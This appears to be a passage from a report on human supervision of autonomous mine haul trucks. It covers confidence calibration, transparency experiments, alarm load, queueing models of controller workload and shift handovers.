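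| Network loss | Time since the truck's last message | 2 seconds | Grey truck with a ring showing how far it could have gone | Truck stops; crew stays clear until someone confirms its mode |
| Stale data | Time since the original measurement | 1 second for a moving vehicle's position | Age beside the value, which turns grey | Software stops using the value to clear a path |

A display of the lidar's detection range is more useful than a "lidar working" light, because the supervisor can compare the range with the vehicle's stopping distance. The light isn't enough in dust, where a lidar can have power and return data while detecting only the nearest part of the cloud. Rain can shorten the detection range and, by making the road slippery, lengthen the stopping distance at the same time.

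Position errors are harder to detect when the satellite signal is misleading. In *State of the (autonomous) haul*, Rowland quotes Sam Wood of Navtech Radar, who lists solar activity, cheap jammers and spoofing among the risks to satellite positioning. A truck can detect jamming because the signal is drowned out, but a spoofer sends a false signal, so the estimated error could stay small while the truck is metres from where the map shows it. To detect this, the truck needs an independent check, such as radar measurements of mapped features. Wood, whose company sells radar, acknowledges that mines are dusty and have few distinctive features, which would make this check harder.

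The truck and the controller use the same map, so an outdated map can mislead both. The scan of the ground is useful because it doesn't depend on the map, but it can't find every error. For example, a turning loop that exists in the software but has no signs on the ground would pass a height check.

The worst way to display a failed link is to leave the truck's symbol where it was, because a moving truck would then look parked. The ring in the table should grow at the truck's last reported speed until the truck has had time to detect the loss and stop. The display should also list vehicles that ought to be reporting but aren't. A missing symbol is hard to notice if it never appeared, as with the truck that wasn't broadcasting after its restart in October 2018.

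A display can show an out-of-date position even when the radio link is working. If a light vehicle's receiver freezes, its radio may keep sending the same position, and each message will arrive on time. The software should therefore measure the position's age from when the receiver calculated it, not from when the message reached the control room.

### What a confidence score means

Detectors often attach a confidence score to their results, such as "object, 90%". A score is calibrated if it matches how often the detector is right. Suppose a truck stops 100 times for possible objects. The detector gives 50 of them a score of 90%, and 45 are real. It gives the other 50 a score of 60%, and 30 are real. Both scores are calibrated. If only 35 of the first 50 had been real, the detector would have been right about 70% of them and overconfident by 20 percentage points.

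A calibrated score can still be uninformative. If 75 of 100 stops were for real obstacles, a detector that gave every stop a score of 75% would be calibrated, but its score wouldn't help a supervisor tell a rock from dust.

Good calibration overall can also hide poor calibration in the conditions that matter most. Suppose a system gives 1,000 detections a score of 90%. In clear air, 828 of 900 are correct (92%), but in dust, only 72 of 100 are. Overall, 900 of the 1,000 are correct, which matches the score, yet the score is far too high for detections in dust. Engineers should check calibration separately for dust, rain, night and each type of road, even though collecting enough cases in the rarer conditions may take months.

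Even with a calibrated score, the controller still has to decide what to do. A 90% chance that an object is dust leaves a 10% chance that it is something else, and a controller shouldn't release a truck towards a possible person at those odds.

### Does showing confidence help?

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) reports an experiment that tested both explanations and confidence information. In it, 131 university students chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions. A decision aid recommended one of the vehicles and was right 75% of the time. Participants had up to 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle, and learned after each mission whether they had been right.

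For half the missions, the screen showed only how much weight the aid gave to travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle. For the other half, it also showed how the aid had scored both vehicles and which conditions, such as rain, it had taken into account. This let participants notice when the aid had missed a condition or miscalculated its effect.

The researchers also gave 67 of the participants a confidence label with each recommendation. Participants learned in training that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels were perfectly calibrated because the researchers had planned which recommendations would be wrong.

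| Result | Fewer reasons | More reasons | No confidence label | Confidence label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice | 86% | 91% | 88% | 89% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 72% | 73% | 73% | 72% |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.7 s | 10.7 s | 11.3 s | 11.1 s |

More reasons led to better and faster decisions. Since three-quarters of the advice was correct, this meant about four more good decisions per 100 missions. Almost all of the improvement came from accepting good advice, and participants were hardly any better at rejecting bad advice. Confidence labels made no significant difference to any overall result and didn't make the reasons more useful.

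Participants paid attention to the labels. When the aid was "somewhat confident", they rejected 74% of its wrong advice, compared with 64% when it was "highly confident". But they also accepted less of its correct advice, 87% compared with 91%, which roughly cancelled out the gain.

The design left little room for the labels to improve decisions. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so someone who looked only at the label should have accepted every recommendation. The label could help only by prompting people to check more carefully, but they had no other task and were free to check every time anyway.

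An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues discuss, had a more positive result. Pilots received advice about ice on their aircraft, and those who saw the system's changing confidence were less likely to follow wrong advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. Low-confidence advice was right 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually the right choice. Some pilots rejected all of it, including the correct advice.

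Other work favours showing uncertainty, at least in some forms. Chen and colleagues describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which a display coloured sources of information green, yellow or red according to their reliability, which depended partly on their age. When the task became demanding, performance fell less among people with this display than among people using the decision aid without it. Tatasciore and colleagues cite studies in which notes about uncertain conditions, such as the effect of fog on a vehicle's speed, helped when people could also see the aid's reasoning.

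These studies suggest that a supervisor benefits more from knowing what is uncertain than from seeing an overall confidence level. A message such as "Can't confirm object, dust on lidar" gives a controller something to check, which "62% confident" doesn't. This is an inference from laboratory tasks in which no participants supervised haul trucks. A busy controller might also get more out of a simple confidence label than students with plenty of time did.

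The form of the display also matters. Chen and colleagues' review found no clear consensus on which form is best, but it suggests using ranges or graphics because people find numerical probabilities confusing, especially extreme ones. An increase from 95% to 99% in the probability of being correct looks small, but it reduces the expected errors from five in 100 to one.

Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2017) found in *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* that adding uncertainty information didn't further increase operators' trust, which isn't necessarily a failure.

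### Robots that report their own competence

Some robots can assess a whole task before starting it. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) tested how these assessments affect the people working with the robot. The 155 online participants guided a simulated robot across a map with hidden craters, and could steer it themselves or let it drive. Before some tasks, the robot's software simulated the journey 100 times and summarised the results as one of five confidence labels, from "very bad" to "very good".

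Teams failed significantly fewer tasks with accurate confidence reports than with none. Participants steered more when the reported confidence was low and left more of the driving to the robot when confidence was high. They also abandoned more tasks, which may have been sensible when the robot was likely to fall into a crater. Their trust ratings didn't rise significantly.

In another condition, the software chose the labels at random, and participants tended to follow those as well. This matters for mines because a controller who sees "very good confidence" may watch a truck less closely, and if the self-assessment is wrong, the display has made the situation worse. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) describes a related study in which supervisors managed simulated deliveries. Those who received reports on both the likely outcome and the quality of the robot's planning completed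 more deliveries on average than the other groups, and their trust was only slightly higher.

People also have to notice the report. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (2026) checked for this by having participants state the robot's reported success rate before they watched it attempt a task. Participants also answered separate questions about whether they expected the robot to succeed and whether they trusted it to do the task alone. Separating expectation from trust would also be useful in a control room, because someone might expect a truck to get down a wet ramp and still want to watch it.

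An assessment made before the task can soon be wrong. Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, developed a method for updating it:

1. Before the robot sets off, its software simulates the task and stores where the robot should be at each moment.
2. While the robot drives, the software calculates how likely a result at least as far from the prediction would be. A value near 1 is unsurprising, and a value near 0 is very surprising.
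3. If the value falls below a threshold, the software runs new simulations and reports a new level of confidence.

A truck could apply the same check to its speed. Suppose its model predicts a speed of 30 km/h when the truck brakes on the north ramp, with a standard deviation of 1 km/h. A speed of 31 km/h gives a value of about 0.32, which is unremarkable. A speed of 33 km/h gives about 0.003, which suggests that the truck isn't slowing as it should.

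In the researchers' simulations, the value averaged 0.88 when the robot had an accurate model of its surroundings. It fell to 0.16 when an unknown patch of ground slowed and disturbed the robot, and to 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked its way. A higher threshold triggered more reassessments, which made the reported confidence more accurate but used more computing time.

The check took about 0.003 seconds, but each reassessment took 46 seconds on average. A truck travelling at 40 km/h would cover about 500 metres in that time. It should therefore slow down or stop as soon as the check fails, and reassess its confidence afterwards. Conlon and colleagues included only a small demonstration with a human supervisor, so the experiment shows that the method can detect changes but not that it helps people respond to them.

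### Conditions the software can't name

A surprise check can sometimes reveal a problem that nobody anticipated. The software doesn't need a category for spilled oil to detect that a truck is taking too long to slow down. The display should show what the software measured, such as "Slowing less than expected, cause unknown", rather than guess at a cause such as "wet road".

A vehicle can also check whether its surroundings are familiar. In *Robotic Self-Assessment of Competence* (2020), a robot that could drive through corridors but not laboratory rooms compared each place with those it had seen before. If it didn't recognise a place, it asked a person whether it could operate there, then applied the answer to similar places. A truck could do something similar on a new ramp, but the question should go to someone who can see the road, because a controller 1,500 kilometres away may not know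 the answer.

Neither approach works when a dangerous situation looks normal in all the data. The drill rig with the incorrect digital boundary, for example, was where its software expected it to be. A display for such a machine could list the checks with their times, such as "Grip tested 13:50, sensor range 80 m, map surveyed 12:15", so that a supervisor can see what the software has and hasn't checked. It shouldn't reduce everything to one green "safe" light.

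Field crew also need a quick way to report what the sensors miss. If a grader driver reports mud on the north ramp, the trucks there should slow down immediately, even if the last friction test was good. The screen should show the report and its time beside the test result, and the lower speed limit should stay in place until someone has inspected the ramp.

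## Alarms and attention when one person supervises many machines

The displays described so far suit someone looking at one truck, but a controller may have 25. A message that is useful from one truck can be a nuisance when they all send it. If each truck briefly slows or stops six times an hour and reports the reason each time, the controller gets 150 messages an hour, or one every 24 seconds, and most need no action. When rain starts, eight trucks may each send a warning about grip, and the controller has to work out that all eight are on the same ramp.

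Someone watching a single machine remembers what it has just been doing. A controller supervising many trucks was probably dealing with another one when truck 12 stopped, so the screen has to show truck 12's last few minutes as well as its current state. Even a good message about truck 12 doesn't show whether the controller should deal with that truck next.

### What researchers found in control rooms

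The figure of 25 trucks per controller comes from a controller whom Pascoe interviewed and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues quote. In a manned pit, the controller said, 40 drivers could think about a problem and deal with it themselves. Now one controller and one builder planned all the work for 25 trucks: "it doesn't stop; it's relentless". The figure is one person's estimate of an average, so it isn't an industry norm. Another control room had ten controllers for 100 driverless trucks, though they may not all have worked at the same time.

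Pascoe (2023) interviewed 25 employees at one Western Australian mine for *From truck driver to systems engineer*. The employees described the work that automation had left to people, such as building the virtual mine model, clearing objects that trucks had detected and calling trucks in to be loaded. In the last two tasks, a truck waits until somebody acts, so slow responses reduce production.

The workload is also uneven. A supervisor may have a long quiet period and then face a network outage, a sliding truck and a breakdown at once. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues report that this unpredictability adds to stress, as do interruptions. For example, routine requests for site access interrupt people who are building the mine model, which takes sustained concentration.

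The broadest evidence comes from Chirgwin's six years of observation in seven Australian control rooms. The most obvious change from manned to autonomous fleets was the frequency of tasks. Controllers acted every few minutes and often did several things at once. Several who had worked with both kinds of fleet had expected automation to make their jobs easier, but found their workload had increased.

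Shifts averaged 12 hours, and it wasn't uncommon for a controller to go six hours without a break, even to use the toilet. Some took no break all shift, and often nobody was free to take over. Several fell asleep at their desks. Companies also kept adding jobs that had little to do with running trucks, such as monitoring tyres, fuel, weather and creek levels. All the controllers interviewed had to write manual reports on their shifts, although the fleet software could record much of the information.

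Automation didn't cause all of this, since some of the rooms ran manned fleets, and breaks seemed to improve for some controllers who moved to a city centre. Chirgwin also reports health problems among 38 of 50 controllers, including migraines and sleep deprivation, but had no comparison group and doesn't claim that the work caused them. The observations are still strong evidence that many control rooms had little spare capacity. Even an alarm that seemed harmless to its designers would have added to the work of controllers who couldn't leave the desk for lunch.

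Researchers who visited an Australian mine in February 2024 observed the operators of underground loaders and asked them about their work. The operators relied on the system to highlight anything abnormal, but its alarms were only visual, so someone looking at the wrong screen could miss one. The rest of their information came from talking to dispatchers, supervisors and each other. Handovers varied between operators, even though they all had the information they needed to describe the state of the system. The underground crew worked a different shift, and people in the control room felt isolated from them.

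A Swedish mine had a similar problem with isolation. Luleå University of Technology (2026) describes a thesis by Erik Lund that combines a literature review, interviews with technology developers and designers, and a case study of autonomous haulage. *Autonomy for whom?*, which appears to report the same case, found that operators at an open-pit mine had more varied tasks and more procedures to follow, but less contact with other people. The loader and haulage studies each looked closely at one site, so they can identify problems but not show how common they are. Even so, isolation came up in two very different mines. People who rarely talk to the crew depend more on their alarms and have fewer chances to hear about something the alarms don't cover.

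### A queue of 25 trucks

None of these studies measured how much time a better display would save, but even a small saving could matter. Suppose each of 25 trucks needs help every 50 minutes on average, so the controller gets one request every two minutes. If each request takes 90 seconds to handle, the controller is busy 75% of the time.

It might seem that trucks would rarely have to wait, since the controller is free for a quarter of every hour. But requests arrive at random, so several sometimes come close together. If λ is the number of requests per minute and μ is the number the controller can handle per minute, the standard formulas are:

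share of time busy = λ / μ

average wait = (λ / μ) / (μ − λ)

Here λ is 0.5 and μ is 0.667, so a truck waits 4.5 minutes on average before the controller gets to it. Suppose a clear stop reason saves the controller from looking through screens and camera views, and cuts the handling time by a third, to 60 seconds. The controller is then busy 50% of the time, and the average wait falls by more than three-quarters, to one minute.

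The formulas assume that:

- requests arrive at random and independently, at a steady average rate
- handling times also vary at random, with many short cases and a few long ones
- one controller takes requests in order of arrival, and has no breaks or other work
- the trucks keep making requests at the same rate, however many of them are already stopped

The last assumption is wrong, because a truck waiting for help can't stop again. The final column of this table corrects for it by counting the 50 minutes only while a truck is running.

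| Trucks | Time per case | Controller busy | Average wait | Average wait, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 90 s | 75% | 4.5 min | 2.6 min |
| 30 | 90 s | 90% | 13.5 min | 4.1 min |
| 25 | 60 s | 50% | 1 min | 0.8 min |
| 41 | 60 s | 82% | 4.6 min | 2.5 min |

The correction makes a large difference when the controller is very busy, so nobody should take the 13.5 minutes literally. Even with the correction, though, a clear stop reason cuts the wait by about two-thirds. The 30-second saving is a guess, and a mine would have to time real cases to check it.

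A controller who is busy 75% of the time has only 15 minutes an hour for radio calls, reports and other duties. Breaks are a bigger problem, because a colleague with 25 trucks who covers for the controller gets one request a minute but can handle only two every three minutes. The queue could grow by as many as ten trucks in half an hour. This may partly explain Chirgwin's observation that controllers often cut their breaks short when a colleague was covering for them.

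### Grouping alarms that share a cause

Real stops aren't independent. If a radio trailer fails and eight trucks stop together, a controller who spends 90 seconds on each will take ten and a half minutes to reach the last one. Because all eight alarms have the same cause, the screen could replace them with one: "North radio trailer offline, 8 trucks stopped." The controller can then send someone to the trailer and leave the trucks where they are.

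The danger is that one of the eight may have stopped for another reason. In December 2019, staff wrongly assumed that two stopped trucks had lost their radio link, which led to the boarding incident. Software that grouped alarms by time and place would have displayed the same wrong explanation and made it look more authoritative.

The software should therefore group trucks by the reason each one recorded for stopping, and leave out any truck whose reason is different or unknown. The alarm should also show how the trucks will restart. "8 trucks stopped, 6 will resume when the link returns, 2 need a manual restart" is longer, but it shows anyone going to the ramp that six of the trucks could move without warning. Acknowledging the group alarm shouldn't release any of the trucks.

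### Putting urgent cases first

In the simple 90-second model, suppose one request in ten is urgent and goes to the front of the queue, although the controller still finishes the current request first. The average wait for urgent requests falls from 4.5 minutes to about 1.2, while the average for the others rises only to 4.9.

The benefit shrinks if engineers label too many alarms as urgent. When half are labeled urgent, urgent cases wait 1.8 minutes and the rest wait 7.2. Each department may have a good argument for making its own alarm urgent, so somebody has to be able to refuse these requests.

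Even 1.2 minutes is far too long if a truck is about to move towards a mechanic. The system should stop that truck automatically and then alert the controller. Ranking alarms by priority is more useful when a situation is getting worse over several minutes or someone is on the way to a truck. A stopped truck with a technician five minutes away should rank above one blocking the crusher, even though the truck at the crusher holds up more production. This ranking works only if somebody has recorded the technician's job.

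It isn't certain that ranking alarms helps in practice. Amazu's *Analysing Human in the loop for advances in Process Safety* describes a study of process plant operators that compares how prioritised and unprioritised alarms, and paper and computer-based procedures, affect situation awareness and workload. A mine could run a similar comparison in a simulator, using recordings of its own busiest hours.

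A low-priority alarm also needs a way to move up the list. The alarm for a truck waiting for a routine map update might stay at the bottom for an hour while new alarms keep arriving above it. The software could raise the alarm's priority over time, or show how long the truck has been waiting.

### Suppressing alarms

Many stops do not need the supervisor's help. A truck may brake for a grader and drive on 20 seconds later, once the grader has left. If the software waits 30 seconds before sounding an alarm, it avoids interrupting the supervisor, who can still see the truck's mode on the map. The software can also silence alarms that merely follow from a known fault and alarms meant for engineers, such as the commissioning messages that the Northparkes designers cut.

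Unnecessary alarms can also make people less alert to real ones, as earlier communication problems may have done before the boarding incident.

But a stop that is trivial on its own may be part of a pattern. If six trucks each stop for 20 seconds at the same bend within half an hour, the cause may be dust, a badly placed sign or a rut in the road. With a 30-second alarm delay, the controller would not be alerted to any of these stops. The software should keep counting suppressed stops and, when they cluster, raise a single alarm such as "6 short stops at east bend since 14:00."

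Alarms can also stay suppressed after the reason for suppressing them has passed. A controller might silence truck 9's alarms while a mechanic works on it, and the next controller might send it back to work with the alarms still off. Each suppression therefore needs an expiry time, and should also end when the truck changes mode. Some alarms should never be silenced or delayed, such as one for a person near a truck that may move. The 30-second delay would be unsafe for a technician who is already at the ladder, since the truck could drive off before the alarm sounded.

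### Moving attention between machines

While a controller is working on one truck, the screen has to signal when another needs attention more urgently. A small picture in a side panel isn't a strong enough cue, as the 2019 dozer collision showed.

Adding sound is sensible, particularly in a room like the loader operators', where the alarms were only visual. A short spoken message, such as "Truck 7, person nearby", would be better than a tone because the controller could judge its importance without looking away. The screen could then highlight truck 7 without opening its window. A window that opens automatically could cover the controls for truck 12 just as the controller presses a button, and the command would go to the wrong truck.

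Every cue is also an interruption, and people returning from an interruption may forget where they were. If the controller leaves truck 12 halfway through a restart, the screen should keep a marker such as "Truck 12: camera checked, not yet released". The camera check should expire after a short time, because someone may have walked into the lane since.

Many interruptions come from field crew rather than the trucks. Crew members contact the control room by radio, by telephone or in person, and Burgess-Limerick and colleagues point out that they can't tell whether the controller is already dealing with someone else. Callers also may not realize how long their last request takes to complete. If they get frustrated, they are likely to call again, which adds to the queue.

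A shared list of requests could help. A grader driver who sees "Request received, third in line" on the cab screen has less reason to repeat the request. But the driver might treat "received" as permission and drive into a closed area, so the message should also state what the driver must do while waiting, such as "Stay outside the area until control confirms."

### Explanations that people ask for

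Explanation on demand suits questions that are puzzling but not urgent. For example, driverless trucks sometimes take the longest route to the crusher. After repeated network outages or obstacle stops on the direct road, the software may calculate that the direct road would be slower. A controller who doesn't know this may waste time looking for a fault, but doesn't need an alarm about the route.

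Asking takes time too. If a controller spends ten extra seconds per case opening menus, a 60-second case takes 70 seconds, and the average wait in the simple model rises from one minute to 1.6. This is another argument for always showing the reason for a stop.

A long detour can also be a sign of an unnoticed problem. If the controller never asks why the trucks are avoiding the direct road, the network outages there may continue all shift. The software could show one small note beside the road, such as "Trucks avoiding this road: 9 network stops today", instead of explaining each truck's choice.

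Like the controller, people operating machines near a truck may want to know why it made a U-turn while queuing to be loaded. If only the control room can look up the reason, they will have to ask by radio. Showing a brief reason on the excavator's screen would save a call, as long as it didn't distract the operator from the truck reversing towards the bucket.

### Handing over the fleet

At the end of a shift, the incoming controller takes over 25 trucks without having seen any of the day's problems. Software can prepare much of the handover from its log. For an invented fleet, the summary might look like this:

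| Subject | At 18:00 | What the next controller needs to do |
|---|---|---|
| Truck 9 | Suspended since 16:20, mechanic on board | Get the mechanic's confirmation before releasing it |
| Trucks 4 and 15 | In exception mode, waiting for the radio link | Keep people away, as both may move when it returns |
| North ramp | Limited to 30 km/h after mud report at 15:10 | Keep the limit until someone inspects the ramp |
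| East bend | 11 short stops since noon, alarms suppressed until 18:30 | Ask someone to look at the road |
| New dump | On the digital map, signs not yet in place | Keep it closed |

The summary should list unfinished problems and temporary changes and leave out the dozens of finished cases. It could also give the controller a draft of the manual report, which would remove some of the extra work that Chirgwin found.

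An automatic handover summary may look more complete than it is, because it can't include anything nobody entered, such as a grader driver's remark that the ramp "felt soft". The handover may get worse if the two controllers stop talking because they have a tidy table on the screen. The outgoing controller should add anything that seems uncertain, and the incoming one should go through the open items aloud and check them against the live display. Shifts have to overlap by a few minutes so that both have time to do this without also answering alarms.

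A colleague covering a meal break needs a shorter handover, perhaps covering only the trucks that people are working on or approaching. Loader operators also need to hand over to crews underground. When a loader needs fuel or its cameras are dusty, the person who collects it has to know what the control-room operator was doing in that area. A conversation is particularly valuable here because the two may work different shifts and hardly know each other.

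### More machines per person

A controller might reasonably object to all these improvements because management could use them to justify a larger fleet per person. In both versions of the queue model, with 60-second cases, a mine could go from 25 trucks to 41 before the average wait returned to its original level. Production would rise, but the controller would be busy 82% of the time instead of 75%, with 11 free minutes an hour instead of 15.

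The objection has some support from the field. At the site where Chirgwin worked as a controller, the company expanded its autonomous fleet and combined it with the manned one, and workload rose. Controllers in the rooms Chirgwin observed were frustrated that engineers and project managers rarely consulted them about new technology. They would have little reason to believe that time saved by a better display would go towards their breaks.

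Keeping a poor display is a bad way to protect staffing, because a controller with an unclear screen is slower and probably makes more mistakes. The mine should decide the number of trucks per controller separately, after measuring how the new display changes the workload.

No single number of machines per supervisor would suit every site. Twenty-five trucks on dry roads with good radio coverage may need less help than 15 during an outage. CiDi claims that one person can monitor around 100 trucks. This is possible in the simple model, but if each case takes 60 seconds and the controller is busy half the time, each truck can need help no more than once every 200 minutes. The number also depends on training. Burgess-Limerick and colleagues describe semi-autonomous dozer operators who started with two machines and gradually worked up to four.

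A better limit would cover workload as well as the number of machines. A mine could require that controllers spend no more than 60% of any hour on truck requests, that urgent cases never wait more than a set time, and that somebody can cover every break without exceeding the same limits. The 60% figure is only an example, and the mine should check its limits against its busiest hours, because quiet nights lower the average. Time spent busy also doesn't fully measure strain. Some of the loader operators found long periods of monitoring demanding even when they had little to do, so the mine would have to ask its controllers about strain as well as read the logs.

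If demand goes over the limit during a shift, the mine could bring in a second controller or park some of the trucks. It shouldn't rely on the controller working faster. Parking trucks reduces production, but so does leaving them in a long queue.

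## What experiments show about transparency and operator performance

The queue calculation assumed that a clear stop reason would save a controller 30 seconds per case. Experiments can test whether this kind of information makes people faster and improves their decisions. Almost none of these experiments involve haul trucks. Most come from military research, and the typical participant is a student deciding which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission.

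### The usual task

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have used the two-vehicle task from the confidence experiment described earlier for years. An aid recommends which vehicle to send, and the participant accepts or rejects the advice. Map symbols show conditions along each route, such as a thunderstorm, that change a vehicle's scores.

Suppose travel time counts for 80% of the decision. Vehicle 1 needs 20 minutes and vehicle 2 needs 25, but a storm on vehicle 1's route adds 14 minutes. The aid does not include the storm in its calculation and recommends vehicle 1. A low-transparency screen shows little more than the recommendation and the weights, while a high-transparency screen adds a chart of the calculated scores, with a symbol for each hazard included. The chart has no storm symbol above vehicle 1's travel time, so a participant who compares it with the map can spot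 the mistake.

Researchers score these decisions in three main ways. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that a person accepts, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that a person rejects. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well a person tells correct advice from wrong advice:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(share of wrong advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means the person can't tell good advice from bad. This table shows three invented participants who each complete 100 missions with an aid that is right 80 times.

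| Participant | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right decisions | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 72 of 80 (90%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 86 | 1.81 |
| Agrees more readily | 76 of 80 (95%) | 11 of 20 (55%) | 87 | 1.77 |
| Recognises good advice better | 76 of 80 (95%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 90 | 2.17 |

Someone who accepted everything would make 80 right decisions without reading the screen. The participant who agrees more readily makes one more right decision than the baseline but misses three more mistakes. If rejecting good advice causes a minute's delay and accepting bad advice could send a truck towards a mechanic, that participant is the worst of the three. Sensitivity can also rise without the person catching more mistakes, as it does for the participant who recognises good advice better.

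### Reasons help people accept good advice

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) asked participants to direct a mixed team of uncrewed vehicles. An aid proposed a best plan and a second plan for each mission. Participants completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency: the plans alone, the plans with reasons, and the plans with reasons and uncertainties, such as a note that fog might affect a vehicle's speed.

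The plan the aid ranked best was wrong in three of every eight missions because the aid lacked information that the participant could find in the commander's instructions or intelligence reports. Something similar often happens in a pit, when a grader driver reports mud over the radio and the dispatch software has no record of it.

Transparency improved operators' performance and trust without increasing their workload or response time. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence science agency, reports that adding reasons increased the correct acceptance of advice by 11%, to 87%. Also adding information about uncertainty raised it to 89%, which wasn't a significant further improvement.

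In *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2020) gave participants a similar task, defending a base, with the same three kinds of display. Participants again made better decisions when the display showed more information, and their trust was better calibrated. They didn't report a significantly higher workload, but they took longer to respond.

The difference in speed may come from how the displays presented the information. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) found that more transparency made people faster, and suggest that this was because their display used symbols and bar charts where other studies have typically used text. Their 193 participants each completed 120 missions. Everyone saw the aid's final scores, and half also saw how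 it had calculated them. Correct decisions took 13.5 seconds on average with the calculations and 18 seconds without them.

Gegoff and colleagues also scored acceptance more strictly than most researchers. Accepting good advice counted as a hit only if the participant correctly stated whether the aid's information was accurate. The hit rate was 94% when participants saw the calculations and 88% when they did not.

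The same experiment varied the aid's reliability. Both the information and the advice were correct in 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. People who saw only the final scores accepted less of the good advice when the aid was less reliable, but people who saw the calculations accepted about as much from either aid. This suggests that in a mine where detectors often stop trucks for dust, showing what the detector found could help controllers who are used to false alarms recognise real obstacles.

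### People still miss wrong advice

The calculations helped less with catching the aid's mistakes. Participants who saw them rejected 76% of the wrong advice from the less reliable aid, but only 65% from the more reliable one. Participants who used the more reliable aid without seeing the calculations did about as well, rejecting 67%.

The drop from 76% to 65% is uncertain, because participants with the more reliable aid saw at most 12 wrong recommendations each, and the overall test of whether transparency changed the effect of reliability wasn't significant. But a drop is plausible. When an aid is nearly always right, checking its recommendations rarely turns up an error, so people check less, however transparent the aid is.

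*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) pooled six of the Western Australian experiments that compared low and high transparency. On average, high transparency increased hit rates, sensitivity and trust, sped up correct decisions and reduced workload. It didn't improve correct rejection rates, and it made people more inclined to agree with the aid. The confidence experiment showed the same pattern.

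A review discussed below includes a study in which people with more transparent displays accepted more correct advice and rejected more wrong advice. Still, the Western Australian results suggest that a controller who can see the software's reasons may not notice when those reasons are wrong.

In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds for each mission. With 12 seconds, decisions were less accurate and workload was higher. Transparency improved accuracy overall, but it didn't make up for the shorter time. They also cite an experiment in which transparency didn't make up for the drop in performance caused by doing a second task at the same time. Clear explanations are therefore a poor substitute for reducing the number of trucks each controller supervises.

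### Reasons without advice

If recommendations encourage people to agree, a designer might show the information and leave out the recommendation. For example, a dispatch screen could display the queue at each destination without suggesting where to send truck 12. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025), in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, tested this idea with 142 students. Each student completed 60 missions with recommendations and 60 without. One group saw no additional information, a second saw the system's final scores, and a third saw the calculations too.

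Students chose the right vehicle only slightly more often with recommendations (89% of missions) than without them (85%). The recommendations themselves were right 82.5% of the time.

When the screen showed a recommendation, students who had additional information were more accurate than those who didn't. When there was no recommendation, the information made no significant difference to accuracy, but it made students slower and increased their workload. The experiment doesn't establish that the information helps only alongside a recommendation, because the direct test of whether the benefit depended on the recommendation wasn't significant.

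People may have checked the information more carefully when they received no recommendations. They correctly judged whether it was accurate in 94% of missions without recommendations and 93% with them. The difference was statistically significant but too small to justify removing useful recommendations from a controller's screen.

### Letting people choose

Explanation on demand would keep screens simple, but it relies on people asking at the right moments. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. In some missions transparency was fixed, and in others the students chose between low and high.

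Participants chose high transparency in only 41% of missions on average, even though it took one click and involved no waiting. In the larger experiment, 21 of the 88 students never chose it. Having the choice didn't make decisions more accurate than either fixed display did, and in the smaller experiment it increased workload.

In the smaller experiment, the students sensibly tended to want more information for missions they found harder. They rated each mission's difficulty before choosing, and the missions for which they wanted more information averaged 5.5 out of 10, compared with 3.9 for the others. But a mission can seem easy because the person has missed something.

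Raising the stakes made no significant difference either. The researchers labelled some missions high risk and took more from students' bonuses for mistakes in them. Students chose high transparency in 40% of these missions, compared with 37% of the low-risk ones. A mine therefore shouldn't expect controllers to open an explanation just because the situation is dangerous.

The benefit of transparency may also depend on practice. In the larger experiment, students performed similarly with all the fixed displays in the first block of 50 missions. By the final block, those using the high-transparency display were faster and more accurate than those using the low-transparency one. A mine that tests a new screen for an hour could wrongly conclude that it doesn't help.

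### When more information makes decisions worse

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) gives the clearest example of a display with too much information. Sixty participants supervised a convoy of three vehicles through a simulated city. Software suggested a change of route six times in each of three half-hour missions, and two of the six were wrong. Participants could recognise the wrong ones from a commander's messages, which reported whether a hazard on the original route was real or had cleared. They also watched camera feeds for threats and answered questions about the situation.

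The researchers divided the participants into three groups of 20, each of which saw a different kind of message.

| Message from the software | Average number of wrong suggestions accepted, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Route change recommended | 3.25 |
| The same, with a reason such as dense fog | 1.14 |
| The same, with the reason and the age of the report | 2.65 |

When given no reason, participants did slightly worse than chance. Giving them a reason cut wrong acceptances by about two-thirds, but adding one more fact, such as that the report was four hours old, removed most of this benefit.

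Wright and colleagues think it was unclear what the age of the report implied. The age didn't show whether the software was less confident, and participants couldn't easily tell whether fog reported four hours ago would still be there. They may have given up and accepted the suggestion because they didn't know how to use this information. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from the participants' decisions.

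The benefit of the reason contrasts with the Western Australian results. One likely cause is that the reason gave participants something specific to check. If the software reported fog and the commander reported that the fog had cleared, the suggestion was probably wrong. In the Western Australian task, finding a mistake usually meant checking the aid's arithmetic or comparing several symbols with the map.

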